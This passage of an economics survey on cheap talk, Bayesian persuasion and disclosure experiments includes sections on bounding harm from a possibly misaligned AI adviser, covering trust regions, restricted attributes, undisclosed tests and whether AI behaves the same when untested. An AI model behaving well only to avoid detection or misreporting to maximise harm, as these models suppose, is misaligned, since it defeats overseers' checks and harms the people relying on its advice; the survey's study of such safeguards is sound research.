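An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), gives the example of a doctor who reports evidence about a drug to a patient. If the drug works and each piece of evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, about 75 per cent of an honest doctor's reports will be favourable. A doctor who profits from prescriptions can ignore the evidence and make 75 per cent of the reports favourable at random. The patient cannot tell these two doctors apart, however many reports she hears.

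If she starts 60 per cent sure that the doctor is honest and 50 per cent sure that the drug works, she ends up 71 per cent sure that it works, and further reports don't change her mind. If only a quarter of the reports were favourable, she would know that the drug doesn't work, because only an honest doctor would send so few favourable reports.

Cheng and Hsiaw call this mimicking. A malevolent doctor, who wants the patient to choose wrongly, would instead reverse every piece of evidence, which they call mirroring. Mostly favourable reports could then come from an honest doctor with a good drug or a malevolent doctor with a bad one, so the same patient would end up only 60 per cent sure that the drug works. Someone who began 30 per cent sure would reach 39 per cent and still refuse the drug, even if the doctor was honest and the drug worked.

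In general, people are certain to learn the state only if no type of adviser sends pure noise and no type's messages in one state look like another type's messages in the other state. In equilibrium, both conditions hold only if every possible type of adviser is good. If one possible type is good and the other isn't, any equilibrium that conveys information leaves people partly in doubt.

The 2022 version shows that the outcome is the same as in a game with a single message from an adviser who knows the state. Endless messages average out the errors in the evidence but do not reduce the doubt about the adviser. When the adviser is likely enough not to be good, people may do worse on average than if they all ignored it. A policymaker who expects this may prefer to limit the adviser to one message or forbid communication.

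Letting people pay to check the state before they act doesn't make the adviser more honest, because not everyone will find checking worth the cost. An adviser who cares directly about seeming good may become fully honest, but a weaker concern can have the opposite effect and leave only babbling, because it may deter the adviser from mirroring without being strong enough to sustain honesty.

### Limiting what an AI can influence

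An AI enemy could follow the strategy of Sobel's enemy only if it could tell which decisions were important. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen that removes this ability. The principal tests the AI without revealing whether a task is real. With enough tests, a misaligned AI with imperfect memory either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection.

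Fudenberg and Liang model a one-time decision by a principal who cannot detect misalignment and has to limit the harm from it. The principal is a designer who must decide which patients to treat. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The designer can reveal a further attribute of each patient to an AI, which then reports how that attribute is related to the need for treatment, and the designer acts on the report.

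An aligned AI tells the truth. A misaligned AI wants the worst outcome, but its report must agree with the share the designer already knows. Suppose the designer knows that 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and the attribute singles out 10 per cent of all patients. The designer gains at most 0.1, if everyone in that group needs treatment, and loses at most 0.1, if no one does. A misaligned AI cannot get the designer to treat the other 90 per cent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45 per cent of all patients, which is more than the known 30 per cent.

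This protection weakens when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need treatment and that these are exactly the patients with the attribute. A misaligned AI can report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report passes the check. The designer then treats the 60 per cent without the attribute, none of whom need it.

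| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20 per cent | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

Fudenberg and Liang's main theorem covers populations with several subgroups. As misalignment becomes more of a worry, the designer moves in steps from full trust in the AI to none. It first restricts the AI in subgroups where between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, starting with those furthest from half. Once the chance of misalignment passes 1/2, the designer stops using the AI in all subgroups at once.

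The order reflects how much each restriction lowers the best case. In a subgroup where 65 per cent need treatment, restricting the AI raises the worst case from −0.35 to 0 and lowers the best case only from 0.65 to 0.6, so the designer should restrict it once the chance of misalignment exceeds 12.5 per cent. Where 52 per cent need treatment, the best case falls from 0.52 to 0.08, so the restriction isn't worthwhile until the chance of misalignment reaches about 48 per cent.

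The practical advice is to check the AI's reports against established data and to give it only attributes that identify rare groups who may need treatment, leaving the other patients pooled together. But the worst case is severe, since it assumes both that the attribute could have been as useful as possible and that the AI used it to do the most harm. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work.

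### Limiting the response to an AI's advice

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, limit how much the AI's advice can influence the principal rather than restricting the AI's information. The AI reports its belief about the state. With a known probability it is aligned and reports truthfully, and otherwise it can send any message. The principal, who may also have its own information, chooses the decision rule with the highest expected payoff, assuming that a misaligned AI will do as much damage as it can.

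By their main theorem, every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, a connected set of beliefs that the principal takes at face value. If the AI reports a belief inside the region, the principal combines it with its own information in the usual way. If the report is outside, the principal acts as if the AI had reported whichever belief on the region's edge would serve the principal best if the actual report were true.

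With two states, the region is an interval around the principal's initial belief. For example, suppose the states 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the AI's honest probability for state 1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The principal has no other information and minimises its squared error. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives these regions.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the principal takes at face value |
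|---|---|
| 50 per cent or less | None |
| 60 per cent | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 80 per cent | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 90 per cent | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 99 per cent | 0.08 to 0.92 |

At 90 per cent, the principal responds to a report of 0.95 by choosing 0.76. Such a report is useful if it is true, but a misaligned AI would also benefit from sending it when state 0 is more likely. The limit of 0.76 is the average value of the state after a report above 0.76, allowing for both honest and false reports. With this rule, the principal's expected squared error is at most 0.203. It could reach 0.225 if the principal believed every report, and would be 0.25 if the principal ignored them all.

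With two states, the AI's advice is useless if its chance of being aligned is below one half, because a misaligned AI can cancel out an aligned AI's honest reports by claiming the opposite. Cancelling them is harder with more states. Suppose there are ten equally likely diagnoses, the AI knows the right one, and its chance of being aligned is only 20 per cent. Even if a misaligned AI spreads its lies evenly over the nine wrong diagnoses, the diagnosis the AI names is right with probability 0.2, and each of the others with probability about 0.09. Dworczak and Smolin prove that in the most favourable cases with N states, any chance of alignment above 1/N gives the advice some value.

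That value depends on the principal having choices fine enough to use the information. If the principal has only two actions and no information of its own, the best rule is almost always to follow every recommendation or ignore them all. Let G be the average gain from treating patients who would benefit and L the average harm from treating the rest, both measured over all patients. The principal should follow the AI only if the chance that it is aligned exceeds the larger of G and L, divided by G + L. If G is three times L, the threshold is 75 per cent, and below it the principal does better by treating everyone.

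Dworczak and Smolin take the chance of alignment as given, so their rule depends on an accurate estimate of it. As with Sobel's enemy, a clean record justifies a higher estimate only if a misaligned system would probably have behaved differently. The rule may also be too cautious for an AI with a small bias, like the advisers in the Crawford–Sobel model, since such an AI would not try to do the most harm.

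Dworczak and Smolin recommend that people set a decision rule in advance instead of judging each recommendation separately. Their example is an AI that estimates the probability that a scan shows a malignant tumour. Doctors would use intermediate estimates as reported and replace very high or very low ones with the nearest limit of the trusted range. Before treating a diagnosis as nearly certain, they would want support from another source, such as the patient's history, a further test or a second doctor.

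## An adviser bound to a reporting rule or able to prove its claims

When a principal limits her response to advice, as Dworczak and Smolin recommend, the adviser can still say anything once it has seen the state. The outcome changes if the adviser must follow a reporting rule set beforehand or can prove what it says.

### Committing to a reporting rule

The standard model of commitment comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result.

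If the prosecutor could say anything, he would always claim guilt, and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor wins more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then considers each incriminated defendant 50 per cent likely to be guilty and convicts all 60, although she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

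The judge's beliefs are still right on average. She assigns a probability of guilt of 1/2 to 60 defendants and zero to 40, which averages 0.3, the share who are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit on the beliefs an adviser can produce in a rational principal. The prosecutor wins as many convictions as the limit allows, because the evidence against each convicted defendant is only just strong enough to convict. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, as she would by acquitting everyone.

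In the uniform-quadratic case, by contrast, a committed adviser would reveal everything. Its expected loss is again the principal's plus b². Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the adviser therefore cannot get its loss below b², which it reaches by reporting the state truthfully. This holds even at b = 0.4, where cheap talk conveys nothing. Commitment stops the adviser from shading its report once it has seen the state, without changing its preferences.

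The two cases differ in how the adviser's payoff depends on the principal's beliefs. With squared-error losses, the adviser loses as much from the principal's uncertainty as the principal does. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief reaches 1/2, so he wants to raise that belief just to that level for as many defendants as possible. Closer preferences can then lead the adviser to reveal less, the reverse of Crawford and Sobel's result. For example, if the judge were willing to convict at a probability of 0.4, the prosecutor would choose an investigation that incriminated 45 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30.

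Commitment can also benefit the adviser without helping the principal. Wolitzky gives an example from Lipnowski and Ravid with the same structure as Barton's salesperson. The salesperson earns 1 for selling product A and 2 for selling B. Without commitment, the customer buys B only half the time when the salesperson recommends it, so the salesperson earns 1 on average from recommending either product.

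Suppose the salesperson commits to the same reporting rule, recommending B whenever B is good and one time in three when A is good. After a recommendation of B, the customer is again exactly 75 per cent sure that B is good, but she can now buy it every time without tempting the salesperson to recommend it more often. The salesperson recommends B with probability 2/3 and earns 5/3 on average. The customer gains 1/3 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so her expected payoff is 1/9 with or without the commitment, compared with 1/3 if she knew which product was good.

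### Commitment that sometimes fails

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where commitment is plausible. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, schools set grading policies in advance, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients. But Wolitzky thinks assuming commitment is often inappropriate, and some commitments hold only part of the time. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank follows its official reporting rule with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader wants. A firm that reads the report cannot tell which happened.

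The same problem could arise in the prosecutor's case. Suppose the judge sees the true result of the investigation with probability ρ, and otherwise sees an incriminating result that the prosecutor has substituted. If ρ is 0.5, even a perfectly accurate investigation leaves 35 of the 70 innocent defendants looking guilty. Only 30 of the 65 incriminated defendants are then guilty, so the judge acquits them all. A formula from Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, puts the lowest useful ρ at

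(q − μ) / (q(1 − μ)),

where μ is the initial probability of guilt and q the probability at which the judge convicts. With μ = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this is 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

While ρ is above 4/7, the prosecutor can make up for the tampering by choosing a more accurate investigation. At ρ = 0.8, he would choose one that incriminates two in seven innocent defendants instead of three in seven, and he would again win 60 convictions. A small fall in reliability therefore doesn't reduce his convictions unless it takes ρ below 4/7, in which case they drop from 60 to none.

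### Claims that the adviser can prove

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied advisers who cannot lie but can withhold information. Such an adviser may end up revealing everything, even without committing to a reporting rule, through a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and a buyer pays whatever she expects the product to be worth. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it or say nothing. If every seller said nothing, the buyer would pay 2, so a seller with quality 3 would do better to prove it and get 3. Silence would then mean a quality of 1 or 2, and the buyer would pay a silent seller only 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would now prove it too, so only a seller with quality 1 would stay silent, and the buyer would learn the quality in every case.

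This seller always wants the buyer to think the quality is higher, just as Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability. With cheap talk, the buyer therefore learns nothing from praise. If the seller can prove the quality, the buyer can treat silence as bad news, because a seller with good news would have shown it. But the buyer must know which way the seller is biased. If some sellers wanted her to think the quality was low, they might also stay silent when it was 3.

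Unravelling also fails if the seller may have nothing to show. Suppose that half of the sellers at each quality have no evidence, either because they don't know the quality or cannot prove it. Sellers who can prove a quality of 2 or 3 still do so, while those with evidence of quality 1 say nothing. Three-quarters of silent sellers then have no evidence, and their average quality is 2. The other quarter have evidence of quality 1. The buyer pays silent sellers 1.75, so those hiding a quality of 1 get 0.75 more than their product is worth, at the expense of those without evidence.

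People may also be too trusting when an adviser says nothing. Fréchette and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that principals make this mistake and that advisers disclose less as a result. They also cite field studies in which unravelling failed for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

The argument suggests asking an AI adviser for evidence that the user can check, such as the documents or calculations behind a recommendation. If the user knows that the system has this evidence, she can treat a refusal to show it as bad news, but she can conclude less if the system may not have it.

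### A go-between who adds noise

Goltsman and colleagues consider a third possibility, a neutral mediator. The adviser reports to the mediator, who recommends a decision by a fixed rule, and the principal can ignore the recommendation. The mediator helps by adding noise. A mediator who only passed on or shortened the adviser's reports would be useless, because the adviser could do that itself.

At b = 1/4, for example, plain talk conveys nothing. Suppose the adviser tells a mediator whether the state is below or above 1/6. If it is below, the mediator recommends 1/4. If it is above, the mediator recommends 7/12 with probability 9/10 and 1/4 otherwise. The principal does best to follow either recommendation, because each equals the average of the states that lead to it.

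An adviser who sees 1/6 wants 5/12, which is halfway between the two recommendations, so it is willing to tell the truth. Without the noise, the principal would respond to a report of "below" by choosing 1/12, and the adviser would rather say "above". The noise makes the low recommendation less precise but raises the decision that follows it, so an adviser who sees a low state no longer gains by exaggerating. The principal's expected loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625.

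Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can reduce the principal's loss below b(1 − b)/3 and that a rule of this kind achieves this minimum for biases up to 1/2. At b = 0.04, the minimum is 0.0128, only 3 per cent below the 0.0132 from plain talk. The table compares the principal's expected loss under four arrangements.

| Bias b | Plain talk | Best mediator | Adviser decides, up to 1 − b | Committed adviser |
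|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0057 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0121 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0 |

When b is at most 1/8, the two parties can do as well as the best mediator by talking twice, using Krishna and Morgan's method. In Wolitzky's example with b = 1/10, the adviser first says whether the state is above 1/5. If it is, a lottery gives the adviser a 5/9 chance to say whether the state is also above 2/5. An adviser who sees a state just below 1/5 and exaggerates risks losing the lottery and getting a decision of 0.6, far above the 0.3 it wants. The parties can run the lottery themselves by each naming a number from 0 to 99 at the same time. The last two digits of the sum decide the result, so neither party can control it alone. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, Goltsman and colleagues show that no conversation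 with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator.

### Commitment and proof in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested commitment and proof together with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The principal earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the adviser earned $2 if the guess was red. The adviser first chose a reporting rule, which the principal could see. Except in the groups with full commitment, the adviser then learned the colour and could secretly revise the rule. The message came from the original rule with probability ρ (0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the group) and otherwise from the revised rule. In half the groups, the adviser could send any message. In the others, it had to name the true colour or say nothing.

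Theory predicts that commitment makes advice more informative when advisers can lie, because it makes some of what they say credible. It also predicts that commitment makes advice less informative when advisers can only tell the truth or stay silent, because it lets them hide good news. A fully committed adviser in this second condition would stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. After silence, the ball would be red with probability 1/2, just enough to justify a guess of red. Without commitment, an adviser who saw a red ball would prove it, so silence would mean blue.

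The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a fully rational principal would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour. The observed figures come from the last 10 of 25 rounds.

| Probability that the original rule applies | Lies possible: predicted | Lies possible: observed | Truth or silence: predicted | Truth or silence: observed |
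|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80 per cent | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100 per cent | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both effects went in the predicted direction, but commitment had a weaker effect than expected, especially when advisers could not lie. Under full commitment, messages should have been equally informative whether or not advisers could lie, but they were much more informative when lying was impossible. The principals' actual guesses differed by a similar amount, with a correlation of 0.68 when advisers could not lie and 0.22 when they could.

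Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to advisers who behaved as if they had no commitment. Such advisers say "red" every time if they can lie and prove every red ball if they cannot. In an additional treatment that Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017) presented with their early results, the principal needed to be 75 per cent sure of red before guessing it. Fully committed advisers who could lie should then have become much more informative, raising the correlation to 0.79, but it reached only 0.45.

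In this experiment, a ban on false statements protected principals better than commitment did. But the ban was perfect, and every principal knew that the adviser could always reveal the true colour, so the main obstacles to unravelling were absent.

### Whether an AI adviser can commit

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, treat an AI as an adviser committed to a reporting rule that the user knows. The AI sees the whole state, a string of n bits, and the user guesses each bit. She scores a point for each correct guess, and the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1.

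They prove that if the AI uses the rule that is best for itself, the user's expected score is at most halfway between her score without advice and a perfect score. Because she can guess at least half the bits correctly without advice, the AI can raise her score to at most 3/2 of her score without advice, and it may not raise it at all.

A single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3 shows why. The user and the AI can both score only if the bit is 1, and exactly one of them scores if it is 0, so their expected scores add up to at most 1.3. The AI can get 0.6 by using the prosecutor's strategy. That leaves the user at most 0.7, which she could get by always guessing 0. With several independent bits, the AI can repeat this strategy for each, and the user again gains nothing. If the bits are related, a message about one also reveals something about the others, so the AI may be unable to get the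 most from every bit. In an example with six related bits, its advice raises the user's expected score from 3.1 to 3.9.

Yachbes and Tardos assume commitment without arguing for it. Collina and colleagues justify the assumption in their model of competing AIs on the grounds that a developer fixes a model's weights before any user asks a question. Hasani Balyani and colleagues hold instead that deployed models cannot commit to a verified policy, and they use cheap talk as their benchmark.

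Fixed weights can prevent a model from adopting a new reporting rule after it sees the state, but users must also know the rule, as the judge in the prosecutor's case knows how accurate the investigation is. If users cannot observe the rule, the developer can train the model to exaggerate, and users who expect this will discount its reports. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as under cheap talk, even if the weights are fixed. A company that deploys the model can also change its behaviour with hidden instructions, much as the leader influences the central bank.

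Users could learn the rule from a long public record or from independent tests on questions with known answers, if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. On this point, Hasani Balyani and colleagues have the stronger case for most current uses, because a user asking for advice rarely has such evidence about the question at hand.

Even a verified rule reflects the interests of whoever chose it. A developer with a Crawford–Sobel adviser's preferences would choose full honesty, because vague advice would increase its losses. A developer that earns a fee for each sale would choose a rule like the prosecutor's, and customers might gain nothing from the advice even if they understood the rule perfectly.

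## Human advisers in laboratory games

The cheap-talk models assume that advisers misreport whenever they benefit from it and that principals expect them to. Economists have tested this in laboratory games, paying players according to the outcome. As the models predict, advice becomes less informative as the adviser's bias grows. But advisers reveal more than the models predict for self-interested advisers, and they rarely give their advice as a range of values.

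### Five states and four biases

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was an early direct test of cheap-talk models. The state was a whole number from 1 to 4, and the adviser could name one number or a run of them, such as "2 or 3". As the adviser's and principal's preferences diverged, principals' actions matched the state less often. The difference was weak between neighbouring levels of bias and much clearer between distant ones.

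The results were hard to interpret because there were only four states. A principal who learns nothing does equally well by choosing 2 or 3. If that principal chooses 2 when the adviser says 2, and 3 when the adviser says 3, babbling and full revelation look the same half the time.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, used a design that separates the equilibria better. The working-paper version, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), describes it in detail. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the principal could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The principal earned

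110 − 10|a − ω|^1.4

points and the adviser earned

110 − 10|a − ω − b|^1.4.

The bias b was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. The three main sessions involved 92 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer assigned the roles at random in every round, and no two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

The table compares the observed correlations with those in the most informative equilibrium. Each cell gives the prediction first.

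| Bias | What the adviser reveals in equilibrium | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every state | 1 / 0.92 | 1 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | Whether the state is at most 3 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | Whether the state is 1 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

All three correlations fall as the bias rises, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But when the bias is 1.2 or higher, messages reveal more about the state, and principals rely on them more, than in equilibrium. Cai and Wang call this over-communication.

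The extra information didn't always improve decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the correlation between state and action was slightly below the prediction, because principals often misread what advisers meant. At a bias of 4, principals averaged 65.8 points, but they could have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Advisers averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 under babbling.

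The messages still contained useful information. Cai and Wang report how often each message was sent in each state, and those frequencies imply that a principal who knew them could have averaged about 77 points, more than by ignoring the advice. Principals therefore lost because they trusted the messages in the wrong way.

Blume, Lai and Lim describe a similar problem in a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz. Sellers knew the quality of an asset and could make unverifiable claims about it to buyers. Theory predicted no trade, but trade took place, mainly because gullible buyers believed exaggerated claims. These buyers often paid more than the asset was worth.

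### Exaggeration instead of intervals

People in these games more often add something to the true number than send the same message throughout an interval, which is what an adviser does in a partition equilibrium. In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, an adviser who saw 1 wanted the principal to choose 5, and 5 was the most common message in that state. As a result, the state averaged only 3.3 when advisers sent "5", compared with 3.8 when they sent "3".

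Under cheap talk, if the principal corrects for an adviser's exaggeration, the adviser has reason to exaggerate more. Minozzi and Woon (2018) point out in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* that when the scale has a maximum, this escalation ends with every adviser naming the highest number, and the principal learns nothing. In the laboratory, many advisers stop before that point. At a bias of 4, 57 per cent of the messages in Cai and Wang's experiment were "9", but the other 43 per cent still helped to identify low states.

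Numeric messages may encourage this behavior, since an adviser who must name one number cannot easily say "somewhere in the upper half". In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this by letting some advisers type whatever they liked while others picked a number with a slider. The 74 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played 30 rounds in fixed roles. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. The bias was 80 for the first 15 rounds, when the only equilibrium is babbling. It was 40 for the rest, when the adviser can, in equilibrium, reveal whether the state is below −80.

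Minozzi and Woon expected free text to bring people closer to equilibrium, but it moved them further away. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Principals' choices missed the state by 39.0 on average with text and 43.6 with numbers. In the most informative equilibria, the average miss over the two halves of the experiment would have been about 46, so principals did slightly better than equilibrium with numeric messages and noticeably better with text.

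Advisers received most of the benefit from text. At the higher bias, it raised their average earnings by $1.16 a round, while principals' earnings hardly changed. As theory predicts, choices in both groups were closer to the state at the lower bias. However, everyone played the lower-bias rounds second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Honesty or limited reasoning

One explanation for over-communication is that people dislike lying, as in Kartik's models of lying costs. The best-known evidence comes from Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, which had two states, two messages and two actions. Advisers lied more often when they gained more from the lie or when it cost the principal less, so they weighed the consequences (summarised in Hsieh and Wang's *Cheap Talk Games*, 2016). But Gneezy also found that people were less willing to take money from someone else when they had to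 lie to do it than when they could choose the same division directly. This suggests that they object to the lie itself as well as to the harm.

The rival explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, each person assumes that others reason one step less than they do. A level-0 adviser tells the truth, and a level-0 principal believes it. A level-1 adviser expects to be believed, so it reports the number it wants the principal to choose. A level-1 principal expects this and corrects for it. A level-2 adviser expects the correction and exaggerates further. Hsieh and Wang give these messages for a game with states from 1 to 5 and a bias of 1.

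| Adviser's level | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every row conveys some information, but each further step conveys less. The model thus produces both the habitual exaggeration and the clustering of messages at the top of the scale, without assuming that anyone minds lying.

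Cai and Wang assigned about three-quarters of their subjects to one of these levels or to a more sophisticated type. Most of the advisers they classified were at level 1 or 2. Hsieh and Wang ran the five-state game with 118 students in Taiwan and estimated that 39 per cent of advisers were at level 1 and between 12 and 14 per cent at level 0. When the bias was zero, advisers told the truth in 237 of 245 cases, so confusion about the task doesn't fully explain the exaggeration at higher biases.

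Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked advisers' eyes for signs of this reasoning. An adviser working out an equilibrium has to consider what they would say in every state and how the principal would respond. But according to Blume, Lai and Lim's account of the study, advisers concentrated on the payoffs for the state they had seen. Wang and colleagues also reported in an earlier draft that advisers looked much less at the principal's payoffs than at their own. Both patterns fit people who reason only a step or two ahead.

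Advisers' pupils also widened more around the time they sent a message if the lie was larger. Either guilt or mental effort could cause this, and the measurement can't distinguish them. Where advisers looked revealed something about the state. Wang and colleagues calculated that principals could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more by using this information along with the messages.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by observing the same people in several tasks. In the main task, an adviser saw whether a colour was blue or green and could say it was blue, green, or one of the two. The principal then chose among three actions. The payoffs were as follows, with the adviser's first.

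| Colour | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Green | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

An adviser who sees green gets only 10 if the principal believes a true report, but 30 if the principal believes a false report of blue. In the only equilibrium outcome, the principal learns nothing and chooses Z.

Participants also reported private information to the experimenter, a task with no other player to outguess. Their truthfulness in this task poorly predicted their truthfulness as advisers. This counts against a preference for honesty as the explanation for over-communication, because people with that preference should have been truthful in both roles.

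Lafky and colleagues tested for concern about the principal by telling participants whether the current round would count towards the other side's pay. This made no detectable difference, so kindness doesn't seem to explain the truthful messages either.

The most direct evidence came from pairing participants in the same role and having them send each other suggestions about how to play, which revealed what they expected the other side to do. Most truthful messages were the best choice given those expectations, even though the expectations were usually inconsistent with equilibrium. Lafky and colleagues cite Matthias Sutter's 2009 finding that a significant share of advisers told the truth in order to deceive, because they expected the principal not to believe them.

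These results favor limited reasoning as the main explanation, at least in simple games. Wood (2016) reached a similar conclusion from a game with five states that allowed vague messages such as "the state is 1, 2 or 3". According to Blume, Lai and Lim, Wood found some role for honesty but a larger one for limited reasoning.

However, Minozzi and Woon's 2018 experiment produced a result that the level-k account didn't predict. Its 92 participants played a game with only two messages, "High" and "Low". Some responded to each situation as it arose. Others had to plan in advance, choosing a cutoff above which the adviser would say "High" and an action for the principal to take after each message. Minozzi and Woon expected planning to make people think harder about the other side and so reveal less.

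Planning brought the principal's action closer to the state, by about 6 points at a bias of 30 and 12 points at a bias of 60. Advisers who planned tended to set their cutoff near zero, calling positive numbers high and negative ones low, although the equilibrium cutoff at a bias of 30 was −60. Minozzi and Woon think these advisers were following a rule of thumb instead of working out how the principal would respond.

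The explanations also overlap, because level-k reasoning starts from an adviser who tells the truth and a principal who believes it. If people didn't expect statements to be usually true, a level-1 adviser would have no reason to think that claiming a higher number would raise the principal's action. That expectation probably comes from ordinary life, where most statements are true. Because the adviser and the principal both start from the literal meaning, honesty in ordinary life can make even a calculating adviser's advice informative, an effect that the models of self-interested advisers leave out.

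### Telling the principal about the bias

Regulators often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested whether disclosure helps, in an experiment with 80 business students at Indiana University. An adviser knew which of two projects, A or B, was good and recommended one of them. The good project was usually worth $10 to the client and the bad one nothing. The client could instead take an outside option worth between $0 and $10, in which case the adviser earned nothing.

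In some rounds the adviser earned $8 whichever project the client chose, and in others $10 for A and $5 for B. Chung and Harbaugh told clients which payments applied, except in one treatment where the two arrangements were equally likely and only the adviser knew which was in place. In the last treatment the payments were equal again, but a good B was worth only $5 to the client, so the client already leaned towards A.

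The final column of the table assumes that each project is good half the time.

| Adviser's pay and what the client knows | Recommends A when B is good | Recommends B when A is good | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, disclosed | 11% | 10% | About 90% |
| More for A, disclosed | 41% | 13% | 73% |
| More for A, undisclosed | 56% | 19% | About 63% |
| Equal pay, undisclosed | 13% | 51% | 68% |
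| Equal pay, disclosed, client leans towards A | 62% | 3% | About 68% |

Advisers with a disclosed bias would always have recommended A if they had cared only about money. They recommended it in only 41 per cent of the cases where B was better, so their advice remained useful, although clients seem to have underestimated it. A recommendation of A was right 68 per cent of the time, but clients accepted it only 45 per cent of the time. A client who doesn't mind risk would have done best to accept it 68 per cent of the time too.

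Hiding the payments made both kinds of adviser less honest. Clients were wary of recommendations for A and more likely to accept B, so advisers paid equally for either option recommended B in about half the cases where A was better. Like Morris's social scientist, they gave false advice to avoid looking biased. With half the advisers biased, about 81 per cent of recommendations would be correct with disclosure, compared with roughly 65 per cent without it. Some of that gap may come from practice at lying, because everyone played the undisclosed treatment after the disclosed ones.

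Disclosure and equal pay together didn't guarantee honest advice. When clients leaned towards A, advisers recommended it in 62 per cent of the cases where B was better. An adviser who needs to close a sale has a reason to agree with the client even if both products pay the same.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reached a less favorable conclusion about disclosure in 2005. In Chung and Harbaugh's summary of their experiment, advisers lied more when the principal knew about their bias, because they felt freer to exaggerate. Principals didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so disclosure could leave them worse off than secrecy.

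The two experiments may have produced conflicting results because they used different games. Chung and Harbaugh's clients could walk away, so a distrusted adviser lost the sale, and they discounted biased advice slightly more than they should have. Disclosure doesn't remove an adviser's bias, and it is more likely to backfire when principals don't know how far to correct for that bias or have no good alternative to the advice.

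### Whether honesty lasts

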